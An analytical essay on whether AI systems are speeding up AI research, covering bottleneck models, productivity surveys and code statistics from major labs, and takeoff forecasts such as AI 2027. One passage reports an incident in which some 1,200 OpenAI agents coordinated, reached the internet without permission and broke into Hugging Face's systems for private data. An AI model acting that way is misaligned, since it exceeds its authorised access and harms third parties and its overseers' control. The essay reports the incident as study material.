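In biology, an experiment on living cells may take weeks, and chance affects the result. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 per cent, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An AI system could propose a thousand such drugs in an afternoon, but its developers would still wait years to learn which ones worked.

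AI research is closer to programming than to medicine, because agents can change some code, train a small model and measure the loss. But some qualities of a model are much harder to measure, such as whether it gives sound advice about a decision whose results will take ten years to appear. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think that in the near term, narrow abilities are more likely to start improving faster while broad ones continue at their old pace than both are to speed up together. But they allow that a narrow system might discover something that quickly made AI better at everything else, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

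### The last tenth of the job

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI becomes able to do 90 hours of that work instantly. Ten hours of human work remain, so the same people can finish ten times as many projects. Improving the AI any further makes no difference, because its share of the work already takes no time. If the AI instead does its share ten times faster than people did, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, and the speed-up is only 5.3-fold.

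Cunningham and colleagues show that the same can happen inside the technology. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical top speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI gets better at improving whatever is holding progress back.

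Some tasks are still hard to automate. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Many people expect "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, to be among the last skills to be automated.

But the tenfold limit applies only if people keep doing the remaining tenth of the work. If AI takes over half of what is left, people do 5 hours of each project and the limit rises to twentyfold. If it then takes over half of those 5 hours, the limit rises to fortyfold. A company can also reorganise the work. Instead of having a researcher with good taste pick the best of ten ideas, it might have AI agents test all ten. That would take about ten times as many experiments, so the supply of chips would limit progress instead of the supply of good judgement.

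### Several technologies at once

Most of these limits are strongest when software has to improve on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when several technologies help improve one another and a richer economy pays for more research.

Software and hardware can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose that improving software by 1 per cent speeds up the discovery of further software improvements by 0.8 per cent, and that the same holds for hardware. Growth in each would slow down on its own, because discovery has to speed up by more than 1 per cent for growth to accelerate. But better software also helps to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. If improving either technology by 1 per cent also speeds up discovery in the other by 0.3 per cent, then improving both by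 1 per cent speeds up discovery in both by 1.1 per cent, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation of the remaining work advances fast enough. This usefully corrects the idea that a single bottleneck must stop everything. The argument is weakest at that condition because, as Chan and colleagues note, nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

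Hardware feedback is also slow. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, the feedback most likely to keep accelerating is also among the slowest, because it requires building factories. People can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

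### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already passed the point of *self-sustaining acceleration*, at which it would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to be above 1:

1. The returns to research effort, r. They put it at 1, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year.
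2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, and estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points.

The missing quantity, the rise in research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

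Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises productivity, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

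The fourfold figure is probably too high, and people's work is only part of what goes into research, so the true gain is likely to be below 9 per cent. But the threshold is just as uncertain. Other things being equal, it falls to about 9 per cent if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Chan and colleagues assume. It falls to about 7 per cent at tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and rises to 18 per cent at 2.5-fold. Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak is plausible, but it depends heavily on this disputed growth rate. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

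### From capable software to a changed world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each happens at its own speed, and adoption usually takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An American company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

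Business surveys so far suggest that AI is affecting the economy slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Much of this delay would remain even if AI became superhuman. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six years to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would arrive after six years instead of ten, only 1.7 times as fast. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

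In a September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points of agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody soon built and deployed a system that could do nearly everything people can do. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely such a system is to arrive soon.

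Slow adoption in the rest of the economy also does little to slow AI research. An AI company is the first user of its own models, and it can use them to develop their successors without having to persuade a hospital or retrain a workforce. Chan and colleagues warn that much of this automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. A company might develop several generations of AI while the economic statistics barely changed.

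AI can also have effects outside the company without having customers. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete separate cybersecurity tests inside the company. Instead, they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain private information.

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe can even make things worse, because they slow some uses of AI more than others. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

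## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use their own models to develop new ones, and in 2026 all three published figures on how much the models help. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research. Both findings can be true, because code output, completed tasks and progress in AI are different quantities, and code output can rise steeply while progress hardly changes.

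Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half planning experiments and studying the results, and completes one project a week. An AI agent then takes over the coding and does it almost instantly, so the researcher has time for two projects a week. Because code now takes so little time to write, each project uses four times as much of it, for extra tests, charts and tools, and code output rises eightfold. The company has no more chips than before, but it runs one and a half times as many experiments by making them smaller. The extra projects are also less promising, because the researcher had always picked the best ideas first. The company's models might improve only 1.2 times as fast as before.

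### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its method of tracing lines to Claude misses some, and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

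In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their work. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree.

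Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude read every proposed change first. In a test on old code, the company found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Other companies have the same problem. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms released. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. That is about fourteen times the 2025 rate, but the amount of useful software being produced has presumably not grown as much.

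Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise in code output means people have changed how they use code, either by writing more of it for each result or by using it to replace some of their other work. He assumes that researchers' other work takes half of their time and strictly limits what they can finish, so faster coding alone could at most double code output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and the eightfold figure doesn't show who is right, because it would be the same in either case.

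### Whether people finish their work faster

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, although people also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported a 50 per cent productivity gain, and 27 per cent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would have done without it.

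Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. It suspects many respondents didn't think carefully about what the question meant or about their own biases, and it cites METR's evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence on this question is a controlled trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, partly because the programmers spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them.

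The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers were using early-2025 tools, on projects where they already knew what to do. But even straight after doing the work, they misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, and better tools would not obviously correct that error. A survey may still correctly show that AI has become more helpful, but it is a poor way to measure how helpful.

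METR then repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 per cent less. Many programmers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which had largely not been a problem in the first trial. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger.

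Companies can measure the AI's work directly instead. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

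This shows a very large improvement at a task that researchers do. But Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect similar gains in real training. Working on code that engineers had spent years improving, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

A second Anthropic experiment, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, covered more of the research process. Scores ran from 0 per cent, if the strong model did no better than the weak model alone, to 100 per cent, if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, and reached 97 per cent.

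The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, or twenty 40-hour weeks, and used about $18,000 of computing. The experiment shows that a company can buy twenty weeks of this kind of work for about $22 an hour and have agents do it in parallel. It doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, because the human pair put in only about two weeks. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The last caveat is the most serious, because a company needs methods that work on the models it sells.

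Automatic scoring can also hide faults that matter to people. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Some were badly written, and others broke something the tests didn't cover. Reading the benchmark score as a measure of finished work would therefore have overstated that work about twofold, although the AI had no chance to respond to the reviewers, as a human programmer would, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

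### How much people still do

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of how much research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

The growth is more striking than the level. If people still have to be closely involved in the other 74 per cent of the work, and that part takes them as long as before, they can get through at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work overall. The real gain should be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people supervise closely. But another rise of 25 points would raise the limit to about double, and each further point would raise it by more than the last.

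By September, AI was making 91.3 per cent of code changes inside Google DeepMind, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Yet only 11.9 per cent of merge requests, which are proposals to add work to the shared code, were fully autonomous. For the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI along the way or rewrote important parts.

"Fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. An engineer who sent three short messages falls in the same group as one who rewrote the central part of a program, so the 88 per cent doesn't measure how much of the labour is human. It also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 74 per cent, because Anthropic counts work and Google DeepMind counts merge requests.

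OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but harder tasks still needed more steering.

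The company's other figures measure activity. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in Fortune that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. This overstates the figure, because OpenAI counted running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still counts as one agent-workday.

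Spending on agents has risen steeply too. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, notes that the median was about $150 in June and guesses that it jumped when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the rise might reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

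The number of experiments per researcher is a more direct measure of research, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of chips had also grown considerably, so researchers could probably have run more experiments even without agents. A drop in requests for technical help is more convincing evidence. Researchers now post fewer of them on one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to troubleshoot researchers' experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved, so agents seem to have removed a source of delay.

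People still make most of the research decisions. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents write, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 the best model did so 64 per cent of the time.

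Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model could help a researcher who is about to make a mistake, but the researcher doesn't know when a mistake is coming, and following the model every time would mean giving up many good decisions.

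There are a few signs that AI is doing better at choosing what to research. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conferences do, so this is a long way from setting a laboratory's direction.

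Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is probably true of much of the daily work, but the steps may not all be equally valuable, since one good decision about what to train next may matter more than many fixes.

### From faster work to faster progress

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. A speedup of less than twofold would be well below both the eightfold rise in code and the survey's fourfold estimate.

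Researchers disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, interprets this as meaning that people would have to work about 40 times as fast, which seems far too high to its author. He guesses that the figure is about 5 times, and understands that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8.

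A simple formula makes it possible to compare these views:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of people's work)^x

The exponent x would be 1 if progress depended only on how fast people work, and 0 if it depended only on something else, such as chips. If working 8 times as fast doubles progress, x is ln 2 ÷ ln 8, or 0.33. The table also shows what each view implies if people now work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff believe, or only twice as fast.

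| Speed-up of work needed to double progress | x | Progress if work is 4 times as fast | Progress if work is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic, as Redwood reads it) | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 times (Redwood's author) | 0.43 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

All the results are below 2, so Anthropic's August statement is consistent with all of these views, even if its staff are four times as productive. The formula is crude, because x probably falls as work speeds up and chips become scarcer. It also treats the survey's "output" as speed at every task, which tends to make the results too high.

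Anthropic had earlier used a staff survey to draw conclusions about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and their wording may have influenced the answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI could do all of the research. Such poor evidence could lead to underestimates of the acceleration as easily as overestimates.

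### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

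On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was discussing the Gemini 4 series, four models that Google had released between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping researchers to design, tune and debug its successors, and that he did not claim that the process runs on its own.

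Some of the difference is about words, because AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than it used to be. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that the same researchers would now advance at only 80 per cent of last year's pace. If AI makes them 25 per cent more productive, progress continues at the old rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The index would rise steadily, but without AI its rise would have slowed. Releasing models more often doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either, since a company can make several models of different sizes from one set of discoveries.

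The two accounts also cover different periods. The figures on code changes stop in September, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after all four models had come out. But the accounts do conflict on Argon, one of the four. In October the company credited Argon's unusually good score to chips and organisation, and in November its head gave much of the credit for the series to self-improvement. The October account deserves more weight on the size of the effect because it rests on an index and counts of code changes, whereas the "major factor" in the November account could be almost any size.

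Companies have an interest in both kinds of statement. A company's safety report will cause it less trouble if it finds no acceleration, while a chief executive talking to a newspaper has reason to make the technology sound impressive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that Anthropic published its June figures a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, and that some observers wondered whether it was stirring up excitement. However, Anthropic attached caveats to those figures, and its more modest August estimate is hard to explain as hype.

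### Looking for the effect in test scores

If AI research had become much faster, the models should be improving faster too, and they are. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since April 2024, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

That is too early for AI systems doing research to have caused it. At Anthropic, AI was writing only a few per cent of the code at the start of 2025. Epoch AI points instead to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. A company can speed up by finding a better method or buying more chips, so faster progress isn't evidence that AI is doing the research.

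A more recent jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Until then, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index had risen in a straight line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much the line has steepened. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it depends too heavily on a single result, and it can't show why that result was so good.

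Test scores could also miss a real but moderate speed-up. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If AI made progress 30 per cent faster for six months, the best score would end up only about 2 points higher than otherwise. Epoch's uncertainty range for one leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, was about 7 points wide. Google DeepMind's internal index may be more precise, but the company's phrase "no significant acceleration" and Anthropic's phrase "significantly faster, though not twice as fast" could both describe laboratories where AI has sped up progress by a fifth or a third. The evidence is much harder to reconcile with a laboratory already making progress several times as fast.

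### The missing measurements

OpenAI says much of its research aims to get an improvement into one of its main models. Companies could therefore count the improvements that reach a main model, estimate how much compute each one saves, and record whether a person or an AI proposed it. This would link finished tasks to progress far better than counting experiments, most of which produce no improvement. OpenAI accepts that measures closer to research progress would be more useful, but says they are complex to develop and check.

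A company could run randomised trials to measure how much AI speeds up the tasks themselves. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but the company could give some teams a new model a month before the others, or vary the number of agents per team, much as Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour and compute. An outside evaluator could check the results without making trade secrets public. METR has already independently assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

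Chan and colleagues also want each company to publish how it divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Without these figures, nobody can separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips.

Suppose that in one year a company reduces the compute needed to train a model of a fixed ability from 100 units to 33, and in the next year from 33 to 8. Its methods improved threefold in the first year and about fourfold in the second. On a logarithmic scale, progress was

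ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.26

times as fast. Now suppose the company also had 20 per cent more researchers and 20 per cent more chips for experiments in the second year. If progress rises in proportion to both together, they account for a factor of 1.2, and only 1.26 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.05, remains for AI to explain. With the same staff and chips in both years, AI could have been responsible for the whole 26 per cent.

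## Forecasts of how fast the transition will be

Companies' figures can't yet show how much AI speeds up AI research, so forecasters have to make assumptions about it. Some build simulation models to calculate what follows from assumptions about chips, researchers and ideas. Some ask experts for dates or probabilities. Others extend a trend, such as AI companies' revenue, until it reaches a level that they think only very capable AI could produce.

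Many forecasts appear to disagree because they measure different periods. One forecaster measures from when AI can do a fifth of the economy's mental work, another from when it can replace every programmer at an AI company. Planned Obsolescence points out that people who expect "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work) within a year or two often mean something less capable by it than others do. They measure from an earlier point, so the rest of the transition looks longer.

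An arrival date also doesn't show how fast the transition will be. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040, while another expects human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence three months later. Superintelligence arrives about ten years later in the second forecast, but once the transition begins, people have three months to react instead of ten years.

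### From a fifth of all tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100 per cent. He used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that can do all of these tasks, then guessed how much less would be enough for 20 per cent of them. The difference between these two amounts of compute largely determines how fast a transition the model predicts.

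If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take four years at a steady pace. But AI that can do a fifth of all tasks can also do some of the research on chips and software. If this doubles the pace of progress from the halfway point, the second half takes one year instead of two, and the total is three years. With the same speed-up, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half.

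Overall, Davidson estimated about a 25 per cent chance that the period would last less than a year, a 50 per cent chance that it would last less than three years and an 80 per cent chance that it would last less than ten. Nobody has a good way to measure the gap in advance, so these figures depend heavily on his guess at its size.

Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, estimates the training requirement in the same way and also simulates investment and economic growth. Both models measure takeoff mainly by economic output. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE predicts AGI in 2034 under its median settings. Davidson's model predicts 2040 under its original settings, but the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data, because chips and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. The project adds that neither model's creators claim it handles the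 period after full automation of AI research well. Both models are therefore more useful for estimating when a transition might start than how fast its last part would go.

### Years of progress in a single year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress software improvements alone would bring once AI can do all AI research. Their main estimate is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

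Their result depends on how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research (they consider 2 to 32 times as fast), on the returns to research effort, r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A low limit can end an explosion early even if r starts well above 1.

The advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years, so the 60 per cent figure is the chance of at least one more advance of roughly that size within a year. The figure doesn't cover whether such an advance would reach superintelligence, which depends on how capable AI already is when it takes over the research.

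### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that is over within a single year. Its supporting paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland 2025), forecasts the time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence, assuming that training compute does not increase in between. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best programmer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher.

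Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each stage would take if people did all the research. They then estimated how much AI would speed up that research at each milestone, and simulated the result.

| Stage | Time with people only | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
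| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

Research that would take humans about 118 years takes about 13 months. Coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but the first speed-up in research is only fivefold because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

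The later numbers are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for how long humans alone would take to complete the last stage is 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to beyond 2100. They acknowledge relying substantially on intuition. "About a year" is the middle of a range that includes both a sudden takeoff and almost no takeoff, and readers can easily forget this when a scenario follows only one path.

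The starting date was also an assumption. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which accompanied the scenario, gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in its models. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

### How the forecast changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model. It estimates the time from an "Automated Coder", which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to an AI that is much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. The most important input is how quickly AI improves at research taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas keep getting harder to find, and the forecast depends on how these two effects compare.

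With Lifland's median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at the *AI 2027* rate and six and a half years at the new one. But in 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings still kept getting faster. The new model also includes growth in the company's stock of chips, which shortens takeoff.

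In 26 per cent of Lifland's simulations, the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year, and in 43 per cent it took less than three. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, factories and the rest of the economy. Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at 25 per cent, but he measures a different period, from a point before AI can do most jobs to the point when it can do all of them.

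The new model also put the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later. The project says that corrections to its modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of software research, and a bug had made it overestimate how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Such errors are a good reason not to take the output of any single model, including the new one, too seriously.

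Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he relaxed one of his requirements for an Automated Coder, cutting the length of coding task it must complete reliably from three years to one. In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the length of takeoff was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

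Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then added the time a company needs to train new models with its improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen delays by giving a 25 per cent chance that takeoff must take at least six months. All three forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out any decision by governments or companies to slow down.

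### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, close to the output of the world economy. The AI Futures Project, which made this calculation, admits that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

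Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

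log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. Starting instead from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the answer is 13 months. Starting from a gain of 1.2-fold, the upper end of what METR measured in its trial, it is 33 months. The method is fairly robust for this purpose, since a large disagreement about the present moves the date by less than two years.

The assumed growth curve can matter more. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the forecast for an Automated Coder was 2034 if METR's time horizons keep growing at a constant exponential rate, five years later than if that rate rises over time. Using the faster growth seen since 2024, the constant rate gave 2030.

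These extrapolations all estimate when takeoff will start. They can't be used to predict its speed, because the trends come from a period when people did most of the research, which will stop being true during takeoff.

### Asking AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which collected answers from 2,778 people in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

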